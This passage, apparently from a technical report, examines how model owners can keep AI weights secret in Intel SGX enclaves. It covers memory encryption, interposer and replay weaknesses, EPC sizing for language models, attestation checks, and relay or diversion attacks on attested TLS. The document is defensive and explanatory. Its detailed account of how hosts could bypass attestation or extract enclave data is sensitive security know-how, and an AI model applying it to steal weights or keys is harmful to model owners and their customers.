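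The hardest problem was aliasing, in which two system addresses lead to the same place in a memory module. The processor decides by address whether an access touches enclave memory, so the kernel can get around the check by using an unprotected address that leads to the same place as a protected one. Client SGX would have detected changes made this way through its tags and tree.

Scalable SGX handles this case with an ownership bit. Server memory has spare bits for correcting errors, and the processor uses one of them to record whether an enclave access last wrote the line. Ordinary software that reads an enclave's line gets a fixed value. If an enclave reads a line that ordinary software has written, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. It checks the bit only after correcting memory errors, so that an ordinary fault does not disable SGX.

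The fixed value also hides the ciphertext from software, which is essential when the encryption is deterministic. SEV-SNP, AMD's comparable technology for virtual machines, let host software read the ciphertext but not change it. Wilke and colleagues extracted encryption keys from SEV-SNP virtual machines just by watching the ciphertext for repetitions and changes. The same attack on Scalable SGX needs equipment on the memory bus or a way around the read restriction.

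An ownership bit does not help when two addresses for the same memory location, called aliases, both lie inside enclave memory, because both accesses look legitimate. A malicious enclave could then read or change another enclave's page. Johnson and colleagues found no hardware they could add to detect this while the machine runs. Instead, trusted firmware tests the whole protected region at boot to make sure that no two addresses overwrite each other. Wilke credits this test with stopping an attack that worked on AMD's processors, in which someone with brief access to the memory modules makes them create aliases. The test cannot catch an alias that first appears after boot, and researchers have since exploited this gap with an interposer.

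Servers with two or more processors have another exposed connection, the link over which one processor reads memory attached to another. Intel encrypts enclave traffic on this link with a counter-based method that provides secrecy, integrity and replay protection. Data therefore has a protection on the link that it lacks in the memory module.

### The optional cryptographic-integrity mode

Intel calls the combination of AES-XTS and an ownership bit *logical integrity*. On some processors, the machine's operator can choose *cryptographic integrity* instead, which adds a tag to each cache line. The tag is 28 or 29 bits long (Intel's documents give both figures), and the processor computes it from

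- the ciphertext
- the address tweak
- the ownership bit and an error marker
- a secret key.

If someone alters a line or moves it to another address, the tag will almost certainly not match. The tag is stored in the error-correction bits, so it adds no memory traffic, but this leaves fewer bits for correcting errors and makes the server somewhat less reliable.

The inputs include no version counter, so if an attacker records a line with its tag and later puts both back at the same address, the processor will accept them as valid. Storing a counter next to the tag would not be enough, because the attacker could restore that too. The processor would need a tree or some other trusted record on the chip, and Intel wanted to avoid that overhead.

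Intel's own assessments of the designs, from the papers of 2021 and 2026, compare as follows:

| Attack on memory | Client SGX | Logical integrity | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software reads, alters or replays data | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Physical attacker reads data | Protected | Partly protected | Partly protected |
| Physical attacker alters data | Protected | Not protected | Partly protected |
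| Physical attacker replays data | Protected | Not protected | Not protected |

Cryptographic integrity also helps against Rowhammer, a software attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Wilke knew of no published Rowhammer attack on Scalable SGX, but noted that error correction alone does not rule one out.

In a statement on two interposer attacks, Intel lists the fifth generation of Xeon processors and the Xeon 6 models with P-cores (its high-performance cores) as having this mode. It is less clear whether the mode covers SGX. Intel's technical paper defines both modes as modes of Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), Intel's later technology for protecting whole virtual machines. But the paper also says that SGX can be built on encryption with integrity, and its table of protections names SGX alongside TDX. Intel's statement also recommends the mode in response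 to attacks on SGX. On balance, SGX can benefit from the mode, but having a suitable processor does not prove that it is switched on. The machine has to run the multi-key version of the encryption, because the single-key version cannot use integrity, according to Intel's memory encryption specification (2026).

### Large memory in exchange for replay protection

Intel gave up the tree because customers had begun to use SGX differently. Johnson and colleagues explain that Intel designed SGX for small secrets, such as passwords and fingerprint data, but developers had started to put whole applications into enclaves. Cloud providers also wanted servers with several processors and many enclaves. Without the tree, encryption adds only a slight delay to each memory access, and SGX needs no memory for counters. Wilke gives a maximum of 512 GB of enclave memory per processor, over 5,000 times the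 96 MB of the earlier layout. A model with 70 billion two-byte weights needs 140 GB, which fits easily in the new layout but would be impractical in the old one.

The 2021 paper's comparison table lists Scalable SGX as having no integrity or replay protection against hardware attacks, with a note that secrecy holds only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once. Intel still treats the interposer attacks as outside what AES-XTS was meant to stop, and does not plan to register them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE).

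Critics reply that a technology meant to protect data from the machine's operator should withstand an operator with physical access. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where researchers developed one of the attacks, called the problem a fundamental vulnerability in cloud hardware and said the attack module costs less than 50 euros. Wilke objects to the design, arguing that deterministic encryption without freshness is sufficient only for cases such as a cold boot, so everything else depends on access restrictions that an attacker may find a way around.

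Intel's defence is fair on disclosure, but few model owners will have read the table. Both designs are called SGX, and Intel deliberately kept the programming interface the same. An enclave that ran on a PC with full replay protection should therefore also run on a server without it, and its developer would notice only the extra memory.

Replay protection may still be possible with large memory. *SecScale* proposes letting the processor use data before verification finishes, and replacing the single tree of counters with many smaller trees of tags. The paper reports replay protection at server scale with a modest slowdown. However, it is a research design, and Wilke notes that industry did not adopt earlier academic improvements to the tree. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a fix, because a fix would require changes to the processor's encryption engine.

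Software can fix only part of this problem. Intel suggests mixing random data into sensitive blocks and changing it with every write, so that equal values no longer produce equal ciphertexts. Adding random data only once just makes the attacker's dictionary larger. The method uses extra memory, is more practical for a few keys than for billions of weights, and does not prevent replay.

Intel advises anyone relying on such a machine to check its physical security. The missing integrity tree matters little against an attacker who works only over the network. On a server owned by a cloud provider or a customer, the second premise also depends on who has physical access to the memory modules.

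## Hardware requirements, from the processor to the end of support

The server determines which of the two memory designs protects the weights, how large a model fits, and how long Intel will keep fixing faults in the processor. The host operator usually buys and configures the machine, and the model owner may never see it, so the owner has to set the requirements in advance and use attestation to check the ones that matter for security.

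### What the host must have

The machine needs a processor that supports SGX, and Intel's list of these now contains only Xeon chips. Xeon Scalable and its successor Xeon 6 are for large servers, Xeon D is for network and edge equipment, Xeon E is for entry-level servers, and Xeon Max is a variant for scientific computing.

**Firmware settings.** The BIOS has to enable SGX and set aside memory for the EPC. On large servers it also has to switch on the processor's general memory encryption, which Scalable SGX relies on. The operator chooses the size of the EPC in the BIOS settings, and ordinary programs cannot use that memory. The size is limited by both the processor and the installed memory, so a server with 256 GB of memory cannot offer a 512 GB EPC even if its processor supports one.

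At each start, the BIOS hands over to Intel firmware, which checks the memory settings and tests for aliases. As Johnson and colleagues describe, this firmware also loads the encryption keys into the hardware and leaves SGX off if it finds inconsistent settings.

**Suitable memory modules.** The server needs error-correcting memory, because Scalable SGX stores its ownership bit there. Xeon Max has fast memory inside the processor package, which would suit a language model, but Intel notes that the EPC can only be in the ordinary memory modules.

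**The operating system needs an SGX driver.** The standard Linux kernel has included one since version 5.11, released in February 2021. Adding memory to a finished enclave requires version 6.0 or later.

**Current microcode.** In August 2025, Intel disclosed a flaw in some Xeon 6 processors that appears when they use SGX or TDX (Intel, 2025). The processor could write outside the intended area of memory, which might let an attacker gain extra privileges. Intel rated the flaw as high severity and released new microcode. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* describes the general procedure, in which Intel issues updated components and everyone involved has to install them. The model owner cannot install them on someone else's server, so the owner can only withhold the weights until the machine's attestation shows that the operator has installed them.

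The processor needs **a certificate from Intel** to vouch for the key it uses to sign attestations, which is derived from secrets inside the chip. For a server with one processor, Intel can prepare the certificate in advance because it keeps a copy of the secret from which the key derives. A server with several processors needs an additional registration step. Cloud providers usually download certificates in bulk and store them locally, so their servers do not have to contact Intel while running.

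### The third generation of Xeon Scalable

Until 2021, only small servers had SGX. CRN's *Intel Xeon Ice Lake CPUs To Get SGX With Expanded Security Features* reports that the first two generations of Xeon Scalable did not have it.

According to Intel, the third generation raised the EPC limit from 256 MB to 512 GB per processor, or 1 TB in a two-processor server. On a basic Scalable SGX server, the new EPC's integrity is protected only against software attacks, although Intel describes it as "integrity-protected" in a support article.

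Many third-generation processors have a much lower limit. Of the 38 models in Intel's table, only five allow 512 GB, while 26 allow 64 GB and seven allow 8 GB. The limit is hard to predict from a model's name. The Platinum 8358 allows 64 GB and the Platinum 8358P only 8 GB, although both have 32 cores and the same maximum speed.

| Generation | Launch | Memory type | Default EPC limit per processor | TDX |
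|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-generation Xeon Scalable | 2021 | DDR4 | 8, 64 or 512 GB | No |
| Fourth-generation Xeon Scalable | 2023 | DDR5 | 64, 128 or 512 GB | Yes, at first through cloud providers |
| Fifth-generation Xeon Scalable | Late 2023 | DDR5 | 64, 128 or 512 GB | Yes |
| Xeon 6 | 2024 | DDR5 | 512 GB | Yes |
| Xeon 6+ | 2026 | DDR5 | Depends on model and server | Yes |

In the fifth generation, the limit depends on the product line. Platinum models allow 512 GB, Gold models 128 GB, and Silver and Bronze models 64 GB. Fourth-generation Platinum models allow either 128 or 512 GB, so the buyer has to look up the exact model number. Intel's support article lists only those two sizes for the fourth generation, but the model table also includes Silver and Bronze processors with 64 GB.

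Intel probably labels the limits in its table "default" because a paid upgrade could raise them. Intel sold a service called On Demand that unlocked features already built into a processor, and Lenovo's *Intel On Demand SGX 512GB Enclave* lists such an upgrade for several of its servers. The programme now appears to be over. Maruccia reported in *Intel has abandoned its controversial "On Demand" processor technology* that Intel archived the project's software in November 2025. A buyer should therefore choose a processor whose default limit is high enough.

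### Servers with more than one processor

A two-processor server doubles the EPC but complicates attestation and sealing, because SGX derives the keys for both from secrets inside each chip. The operating system regularly moves running programs from one processor to another. If each processor used its own secrets, an enclave that sealed a file on the first processor could not open it after moving to the second.

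Johnson and colleagues describe Intel's solution, which gives the whole machine a shared set of keys:

1. On the first start with SGX, the processors exchange signed messages through ordinary memory and agree on keys for communicating with each other.
2. They generate new random root keys for the whole platform.
3. Each processor encrypts a copy of these keys with its own hardware secrets, and the BIOS keeps the copies in permanent storage. If one processor fails, the others can still recover the keys.
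4. The processors produce a signed list, the platform manifest, of all the processors that have access to the shared keys.
5. The operator sends the manifest to Intel's registration service, which checks the processors and their configuration and issues the certificates for attestation.

Intel cannot prepare these certificates in advance because the root keys do not exist until the machine first starts. The manifest therefore contains a protected copy of the root key used for attestation, which is separate from the root key used for sealing.

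A customer's site without an outside connection needs another way to send the manifest to Intel and receive the certificates. The site does this once for each set of platform keys, so it has to repeat the exchange if it deletes the keys and creates new ones. Data sealed under the old keys then becomes unreadable, so the owner would have to deliver the weights again.

The manifest also prevents a customer who can extract secrets from one processor from putting it in the second socket of a server that holds a model's weights and obtaining the platform keys from the first processor. Under Intel's scheme, the first processor shares those keys only with a processor that has a membership certificate, which the registration service issues after checking the added processor. A processor moved to another machine must also stop using the old machine's keys.

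Each time the machine starts, the processors also load keys for the encrypted link between them, so an enclave on one processor can safely use weights stored in memory attached to the other. Data from ordinary programs crosses the same link unencrypted.

### How much memory a model needs

The size of the EPC an inference program needs is roughly

E = N × b + K + S

where N is the number of parameters, b the number of bytes per parameter, K the working memory and S the memory for the software itself.

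An image classifier with 25 million parameters takes up 100 MB at four bytes per parameter, slightly more than the 96 MB that enclaves can use on a typical PC with SGX. At two bytes per parameter it takes up 50 MB, which leaves 46 MB for code and intermediate results. That is enough for a small hand-written enclave, but Python and PyTorch may need one or two gigabytes. Running the classifier with them therefore requires a Xeon Scalable processor, even if the weights would fit on a PC. Mithril Security used a third-generation Xeon for its AIGovTool demonstration, which ran a medical image model named COVIDNet.

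Language models also need working memory for each conversation. To avoid repeating calculations, the program stores two lists of numbers, known as keys and values, for every token (a word or part of a word) in each layer of the model. With two-byte numbers, the memory per token is

2 × L × d × 2 bytes

where L is the number of layers and d the length of each list. A common design for a 7-billion-parameter model has 32 layers and lists of 4,096 numbers. This comes to about 0.5 MB per token, or 2.1 GB for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. The weights take up 14 GB at 16 bits each. With 2 GB for software, the total is about 18 GB, which fits on any Xeon Scalable processor with a 64 GB limit but not on the 8 GB models.

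The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB. Large models often save working memory by storing shorter lists for each token. With 80 layers and lists of 1,024 numbers, each token needs about 0.33 MB, so twenty simultaneous conversations of 8,000 tokens need about 52 GB. The total of about 192 GB is too much for a processor with a 128 GB limit, but it fits on one with 512 GB or across two with 128 GB each.

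Owners can also shrink the weights by storing each one in fewer bits (quantisation), usually with some loss of accuracy. The table below uses the same assumptions about conversations and software.

| Model | Weights | Approximate total | Smallest suitable host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier, 16 bits, hand-written enclave | 50 MB | Under 96 MB | PC with a 128 MB EPC |
| Image classifier, 32 bits, PyTorch | 100 MB | 2 GB | Xeon Scalable with 8 GB |
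| 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 8 GB | Xeon Scalable with 64 GB |
| 7 billion parameters, 16 bits | 14 GB | 18 GB | Xeon Scalable with 64 GB |
| 70 billion parameters, 4 bits | 35 GB | 89 GB | Xeon Scalable with 128 GB |
| 70 billion parameters, 16 bits | 140 GB | 194 GB | Xeon with 512 GB, or two with 128 GB |

The largest models are too big for SGX at full precision. A model with 500 billion two-byte weights would fill nearly all of the largest EPC available on a two-processor server, and a model with a trillion weights would need twice as much.

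A program can exceed these limits while loading the model. If it copies the whole encrypted weights file into the enclave and then decrypts it into a second area, a 140 GB model briefly needs 280 GB. The program can avoid this by leaving the encrypted file in ordinary memory and decrypting it inside the enclave in small pieces. Owners also have to allow for other enclaves on the machine, because all enclaves share the same EPC.

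A model too large for the EPC can still run, because the kernel can move encrypted pages in and out, but this is usually too slow for a language model. With the 14 GB model on a PC, the processor would have to bring in about 3.4 million pages for each token it generates. Even if each page took only ten microseconds, a single token would take over half a minute.

### SGX on PCs and the end of the old attestation service

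Intel dropped SGX from its PC processors with the 11th and 12th generations of Core. Older machines still have the feature, but many can no longer prove it to a remote owner because they relied on Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID). In this attestation method, a processor signs as an anonymous member of a group and an Intel service checks the signature. Intel ended that service on 2 April 2025, saying that many products using EPID had passed the end of their support and that its newer products support only the replacement, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP).

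The PCs that lost attestation are also the machines with full replay protection for memory. An owner worried about a customer tampering with the memory modules might prefer such a PC for a small model, but can no longer check through Intel's service that the enclave is genuine. Some older Xeon E servers are a partial alternative because, according to Intel, they support both attestation methods, but their small EPC limits them to models such as the image classifier.

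Even a machine with DCAP depends on software that keeps up with Intel's services. *Intel PCS API versions 2 and 3*, a notice posted by Scott_R_Intel on the company's forum, gives 30 April 2026 as the end date for two old versions of the interface that supplies certificates. Intel had already postponed the date by six months. Operators had to move their software to version 4 to keep getting certificates, even though their processors had not changed.

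### The announcement of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 Intel announced that Diamond Rapids, a server processor due in 2027, will be the last Xeon generation with SGX. *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids* (Tom's Hardware) reports that Intel will concentrate on TDX and provide security updates and support for existing SGX machines into the early 2030s.

Intel's stated reasons are that TDX scales better, is easier to deploy and suits the way companies run large numbers of machines. SGX requires developers to design or adapt a program for an enclave, whereas TDX can protect a virtual machine with the existing software inside. Antipov (2026), in *Конец эпохи SGX* ("The End of the SGX Era"), considers the extra work reasonable for small critical components but a burden for a provider with thousands of virtual servers. LeMagIT's *Processeurs : Intel annonce la fin de son chiffrement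 historique* (2026) interprets the decision as an implicit admission that AMD's approach of protecting whole virtual machines was the better choice for hosting companies.

Tom's Hardware points out that Intel did not give security as a reason for the switch, although researchers have found many flaws in both technologies. Security would also have been a weak reason, since TDX relies on the same kind of memory encryption as Scalable SGX.

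The decision reversed earlier assurances. When Intel launched the fourth-generation Xeon, SecurityWeek reported that TDX was an addition to SGX, not a replacement. An undated Intel support page said there were "currently no plans" to deprecate SGX on Xeon Scalable. As recently as June 2026, Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) advertised SGX as a strength of the new Xeon 6+. A model owner should therefore treat the promise of support into the early 2030s as Intel's current plan, and get firmer commitments in a contract where possible.

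### What the dates mean for a new deployment

Customers will be able to buy new SGX servers for several more years. Hardwareluxx's *Intel Iron Rapids* gives 2027 for the start of Diamond Rapids production and 2028 for its planned successor, Coral Rapids, which will not have SGX. The end of support is a tighter limit. A server that goes into service in early 2027 and runs for five years will run until early 2032, and support that lasts until "the early 2030s" may end before then.

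When support ends, Intel will stop fixing newly discovered flaws in the processor, although this does not by itself expose an enclave's contents. Intel may also eventually close the certificate service, as it did with EPID, and the owner could then no longer verify a restarted machine in the usual way.

A customer who owns the server can keep the old processor and the encrypted weights after support ends, and wait for someone to publish an attack that Intel will never fix. Many models will have lost their commercial value by then, but if the model owner is worried about misuse, the weights may have to stay secret for longer than Intel supports the processor. The model owner could require the customer to return the server at the end of the contract, or at least to destroy the processor and the stored weights.

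A new deployment should also allow for a later move to TDX. Fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors support both SGX and TDX, so the operator could switch without buying another server. Xeon 6 processors with P-cores are the safest choice for large models because they combine a 512 GB limit with the optional cryptographic-integrity mode.

The work needed to move to a protected virtual machine depends on how the program was built. An ordinary Linux program that runs in an enclave through Gramine should need few changes. A hand-written enclave is built around SGX's own instructions and developer kit, so its owner would have to rewrite at least the parts that handle entry, attestation and sealing. This weakens the case for a hand-written enclave, even for small models, if the service has to run beyond the early 2030s. Research systems such as TEEVisor, which runs SGX programs inside protected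 virtual machines, may eventually reduce the work, but an owner starting now should not depend on them.

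## Attestation: proving what code runs, and on what processor

A customer can promise a model owner a fully patched server and then use an old processor, an altered program or an SGX emulator. The third premise is that the owner can detect this remotely before sending anything. The owner relies on a signed statement from the machine, which Intel calls a quote, and the premise holds only if the owner checks the right things in it.

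### How an enclave produces a quote

Intel (2025) describes the current scheme, Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), in its quote library specification. Suppose a model owner wants to send the key that decrypts its weights to an inference enclave on a customer's server.

1. The owner's server picks a random number n, the challenge, and sends it to the enclave.
2. The enclave generates a key pair. It keeps the private key in its own memory and computes d = SHA-256(n ‖ pk), where pk is the public key and ‖ joins two strings.
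3. The enclave runs the instruction EREPORT with d as input. The processor writes a report containing the enclave's measurement, its attributes, several version numbers and d. It adds a tag (a MAC) made with a key that only the intended recipient on the same machine can obtain. The recipient here is the quoting enclave, a small program that Intel wrote and signed.
4. The quoting enclave recomputes the tag. If it matches, the report really came from this machine's hardware, and the quoting enclave signs it with its attestation key. The result is the quote.
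5. The host passes the quote to the owner, whose verification program checks it.

The host carries all these messages, so it can delay or discard them, but any change it makes invalidates the tag or the signature. The tag alone would not convince the owner, because checking it requires a key that never leaves the machine, and anyone with that key could also forge the tag.

### The chain of signatures to Intel

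The quoting enclave generates the attestation key itself, so the owner needs a reason to trust that key. The quoting enclave puts a hash of the public attestation key into the free data field of its own report. Another Intel program, the provisioning certification enclave, then signs the report with the provisioning certification key (PCK). Each machine's PCK is derived from its chip, and Intel issues a certificate for it.

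The owner's program checks the chain from the other end:

- Intel's root key, which the owner already has, verifies an intermediate certificate.
- The intermediate certificate verifies the PCK certificate.
- The PCK certificate verifies the quoting enclave's report.
- The hash in that report matches the attestation key.
- The attestation key verifies the report on the inference enclave.

The PCK also depends on the patch levels of the processor and the certification enclave. A machine therefore has a different key and certificate for each level, so an unpatched processor cannot attest as a patched one.

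Besides the certificates, the program needs other Intel-signed documents: lists of revoked certificates, the expected identity of the quoting enclave, and a list of current and outdated patch levels. A data centre can cache these along with the certificates, as Intel explains in a walk-through of the procedure. The owner should still get the list of patch levels directly from Intel, for reasons explained below.

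### What a quote contains

The report inside a quote is 384 bytes long, and a 48-byte header precedes it. These are the fields that matter to a model owner:

| Field | Bytes | Content | What a check rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRENCLAVE | 32 | Measurement of the initial code and data | A different or altered program |
| MRSIGNER | 32 | Hash of the key that signed the enclave's certificate | An enclave signed by the host or a stranger |
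| Attributes | 16 | Flags, including the debug flag | The approved program with its memory open to a debugger |
| Product ID | 2 | The developer's number for the product | Another product from the same developer |
| Enclave version | 2 | The enclave's security version | An old release with a known bug |
| Processor version | 16 | Security version of the processor | An unpatched processor |
| Versions of Intel's enclaves (in the header) | 4 | Security versions of the quoting and certification enclaves | Outdated signing software |
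| Report data | 64 | Anything the enclave chooses, here d | An old quote, or a substituted public key |

Intel's verification library can also return facts from the PCK certificate. These include whether the machine protects the owner's weights with the original memory protection design or the scalable one, whether the processor's cores run two threads at once (which matters for side channels), and whether the operator can add processors to the machine later.

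A quote doesn't include the machine's location or its operator's name. The certificate includes an identifier unique to each machine, and Intel notes that a verifier can use it to check who owns the machine, but the model owner must already know which identifier belongs to which customer.

### The acceptance rule

The owner should release the weights only if six conditions hold at once:

Accept = S ∧ M ∧ D ∧ T ∧ F ∧ K

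The symbol ∧ means "and", and the letters stand for:

- S: every signature is valid, up to Intel's root key.
- M: the measurement is on the owner's list of approved programs.
- D: the debug flag is off.
- T: the trusted computing base has an acceptable patch status.
- F: the quote contains the challenge that the owner has just sent.
- K: the quote contains the public key that the owner will use to encrypt.

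The owner can check F and K together by recomputing SHA-256(n ‖ pk) and comparing the result with the report data.

Intel's verification function checks only S and T. Its inputs are the quote, Intel's signed documents and a date, so it cannot check the enclave's measurement against a list of approved ones. An owner who relies only on an "OK" result knows that a genuine, patched processor is running some enclave, but that enclave could be one the customer wrote.

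Each condition blocks a separate attack:

**Without S**, the host does not need SGX. It loads the program, so it has the approved measurement and can write that value into its own report.

If the owner does not check the enclave's measurement, the host can write an enclave that accepts the weights and saves them to disk, and its quote will still be genuine, with valid signatures. Some owners check MRSIGNER, which identifies the enclave's signer, instead of the measurement to avoid approving a new measurement after each update. They then accept every enclave they have ever signed, including test versions and releases with known bugs, unless they also check the product ID and require a minimum enclave version.

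If the model owner does not check during attestation that debug mode is off, the host can start the approved program in debug mode and read the weights with a debugger. The measurement does not change, because it covers the program's pages but not the debug flag. A developer can forbid debug mode in the enclave's certificate, but the host can replace that certificate with one it signed itself.

**Without T**, the host can keep a processor with a published flaw and use the flaw to read the enclave's memory.

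Without a freshness check, an intruder who copies an enclave's private key during a brief break-in and keeps the matching quote could present that quote at any later date and decrypt whatever the owner sends in return. Intel leaves the freshness check to the developer, since the enclave decides what goes into the report data.

Without K, the host can let the genuine enclave answer the challenge and then give the owner the host's own public key. All the other checks still pass, so the owner encrypts the weights' key with the host's public key, and the host can decrypt it.

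### Linking a measurement to source code

A measurement is 32 random-looking bytes, and the owner learns the expected value when it builds the program. In *Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning in Untrusted Clouds Made Simple* (2020), Lee, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues ran unmodified PyTorch programs in SGX enclaves with Graphene, since renamed Gramine. Graphene's build tool reports the expected measurement, and the user's own machine releases the decryption key only to an enclave whose measurement matches.

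The measurement identifies one program file, but not the source code that reviewers have read. If an attacker has tampered with the build server, the file may contain a back door, and the measurement will still match the file.

A reproducible build closes this gap because it produces the same file, bit for bit, whoever runs it on the same source code. Ordinary builds often fail to do this because tools write the current time or the name of a working directory into the file, or process files in an unpredictable order. To get the same measurement each time, the developer has to fix the date, the order of the files, and the exact version of the compiler and every library. For a Gramine program, those libraries include each Python package, since the manifest contains the packages' hashes.

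The owner, the customer and an outside auditor can then each build the program on their own machines and compare the results. If all three get the same measurement, an attacker could have added a back door only by corrupting all three builds in the same way or by hiding it in the shared source code or compiler. The customer benefits most from this check, because it did not write the program and wants to know what happens to its prompts. An owner who refuses to publish the code can let an auditor review and build it, but the customer then has to trust the auditor.

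Even a perfect match proves only which code is running. An inference program that can be made to copy out its own weights, like the one with the careless test option described earlier, still produces a valid quote. *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient* (Swami) argues that enclaves that are sound individually can be unsafe in combination, so developers have to analyse all interacting enclaves as a single protocol and make sure that nobody can simulate any part of it outside an enclave. A service might, for example, have one enclave that stores keys and another that runs the model. If the host can imitate the model enclave's request for the key, the key enclave's valid quote does not protect the key.

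### TCB recovery and the grace period

When Intel releases fixes for the processor or for its own enclaves, it also signs a new list of patch levels that marks the old ones as out of date. Intel calls this process TCB recovery.

The verification function compares the quote with the list and returns a status. The owner should reject a quote with an invalid signature or a revoked certificate. "Out of date" means that the operator has not installed an update. "Configuration needed" means that the operator may have to change a setting. "Software hardening needed" means that the machine is patched but the enclave's own code must contain a defence against some flaw. Intel cannot tell whether the code has that defence, so the owner should accept this last status only for a program to which the owner has added the defence.

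Intel publishes two versions of the list, and both are valid at once. The "early" version takes effect when Intel discloses a flaw, while the "standard" version, which a verifier gets by default, follows twelve months later. Until then, a verifier that uses the standard version will classify an unpatched machine as up to date.

For example, Intel disclosed a flaw in Xeon 6 processors in August 2025 and lists it under its twentieth TCB recovery, with an early date of 12 August 2025 and a standard date of 12 August 2026. A customer could have left an affected server unpatched through the spring of 2026, and a model owner using the default settings would have had no warning.

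The grace period used to be much shorter. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that valid versions of the list were once at most six weeks apart. Intel kept an old list valid for up to six months for the March 2024 recovery, and up to twelve for the November 2024 recovery. Beekman works for Fortanix, which sells attestation services, but Intel's table of dates confirms the twelve months.

Until 2025 a verifier could not reliably tell the versions apart either, because both had valid Intel signatures. A host that supplied the list along with its quote could supply the older version. Fortanix raised the problem in September 2024, and in April 2025 Intel began publishing signed evaluation numbers that rise with each recovery, so a verifier can now require a minimum number.

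The delay gives operators time to install updates. Some updates are quick. On third-generation Xeon Scalable processors, the operator can fix certain flaws by loading new microcode, stopping all enclaves, running the EUPDATESVN instruction and restarting the enclaves. The Xeon 6 flaw, however, needs a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer, which a cloud provider with thousands of machines cannot install in a day.

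An owner who finds a year too long can request the early list and set its own limit. The library returns a date with each patch level, and a machine at that level has the fixes for every SGX flaw that Intel had disclosed by that date. An owner might allow thirty days after each disclosure and then refuse to send keys to machines without the fixes. The verifier at a disconnected site may have no trusted clock, so Intel suggests comparing the evaluation number with a stored minimum instead.

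A good status also means less as a processor ages. Once Intel stops servicing a processor model, it may no longer check whether new flaws affect that model.

### Deployments that accepted vulnerable machines

Strict attestation rules are useless if the owner cannot apply them in practice. In *SoK: SGX.Fail: How Stuff Gets eXposed*, van Schaik, Seto and colleagues studied two products that relied on SGX: PowerDVD, a video player, and Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its programs' data private. As researchers published one SGX attack after another, neither vendor was able to meet its security goals.

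PowerDVD is the closer parallel to protecting model weights. It plays Ultra HD Blu-ray discs, whose encryption requires a secure environment on a PC, so an enclave on the viewer's own machine receives the decryption keys. The older attestation service correctly reported many of these machines as out of date, but PowerDVD accepted them anyway. The researchers copied out the enclave's contents on an unpatched machine, worked out the disc-encryption protocol, and could then extract disc keys.

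The vendor's choice was understandable, because a fix often needed a BIOS update that most viewers would not know how to install, and a strict check would have locked out paying customers. A model owner with a few dozen business customers is better placed because it can write patching deadlines into contracts and talk to each customer's administrators. It will still face pressure to make an exception when a hospital's server goes out of date and the only alternative is to stop the service. The owner should decide beforehand how to handle that case, since one exception for a vulnerable machine may be enough to lose the weights.

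### Attested TLS and connections to the wrong machine

The acceptance rule specifies what a quote must contain. The quote must also be bound to the network connection that carries the secrets, and researchers found in 2025 and 2026 that several systems fail at this step.

The Transport Layer Security (TLS) protocol protects ordinary web connections. It begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on a shared secret and derive encryption keys from it. The server normally proves its identity with a certificate for its name. In attested TLS, the server sends a quote with that certificate or instead of it. Intel's version, RA-TLS, puts a quote prepared in advance into the certificate message. Other designs produce the quote during the handshake (intra-handshake attestation) or request it once the connection is established (post-handshake attestation).

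*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses RA-TLS and a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. Neither verifies which server is answering, so an attacker who controls the network can redirect the connection to any machine that runs the same software in a TEE. The researchers call this a diversion attack. Usama and Peg (2026) note in a conference talk that the measurement does not cover the server's name.

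Diversion does no harm as long as every machine that could answer is uncompromised, but a single compromised machine can receive secrets meant for all the others. According to IETF's *RATS Security Considerations* (2026), a draft guide to attestation, the attacker must control the network and have the attestation key of any one machine. A later section covers how attackers have stolen such keys.

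In a relay attack, the owner receives a genuine quote from the right machine, but the owner's encrypted connection is with the attacker. Sardar (2026) outlines the simplest case, in which the quote contains only the challenge. The attacker forwards the owner's challenge to the real enclave and passes the resulting quote back. Condition K should prevent this attack.

Condition K is not always enough. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) formally analyzed seven ways to connect a quote to a handshake and found all seven insecure. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. One of the seven combines a fresh challenge with the server's public key, as F and K do together. It fails if the attacker has a copy of the enclave's private key, because the attacker can then complete the handshake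 in the enclave's name while the enclave itself supplies a valid quote for that key.

The best-known case is CVE-2026-33697, which affects Cocos AI, a system for running AI workloads on protected machines. The researchers told the vendor in October 2025, and the entry appeared in March 2026 with a severity of 7.5 out of 10. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the attacker has to extract the private key used in the TLS session, and the vulnerability affects versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. Cocos AI is therefore not an SGX product, but the weakness is in the protocol, so an SGX enclave that used the same protocol would have it too.

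### How serious the relay attacks are

Sardar and colleagues consider attested TLS one of the weakest links in confidential computing. They stress that the attacks work without physical access, and they list 14 vulnerability entries published by September 2026, including three rated 9 or higher. That count is somewhat inflated because it includes three entries for the first Cocos AI flaw, one each from the American database, the European database and the vendor's advisory. The researchers also compare the score of 7.5 with lower scores for hardware attacks and with two interposer attacks that have no entry. That comparison proves little, because Intel treats those two attacks as out of scope regardless of the damage they do.

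Sakurai disagrees with Sardar and colleagues mainly about how an attacker would get the private key. Sakurai assumes that the key leaks only through a physical attack, and concludes that diversion is dangerous only if it leads to a machine that someone can physically attack. Sardar and colleagues also list software bugs, weak random numbers, and systems that create the key outside the protected environment and load it in later. Sakurai's assumption is reasonable for a small, well-reviewed enclave that generates its own key, but optimistic for a program with Python and hundreds of libraries, because a memory error in any of them could reveal a 32-byte key.

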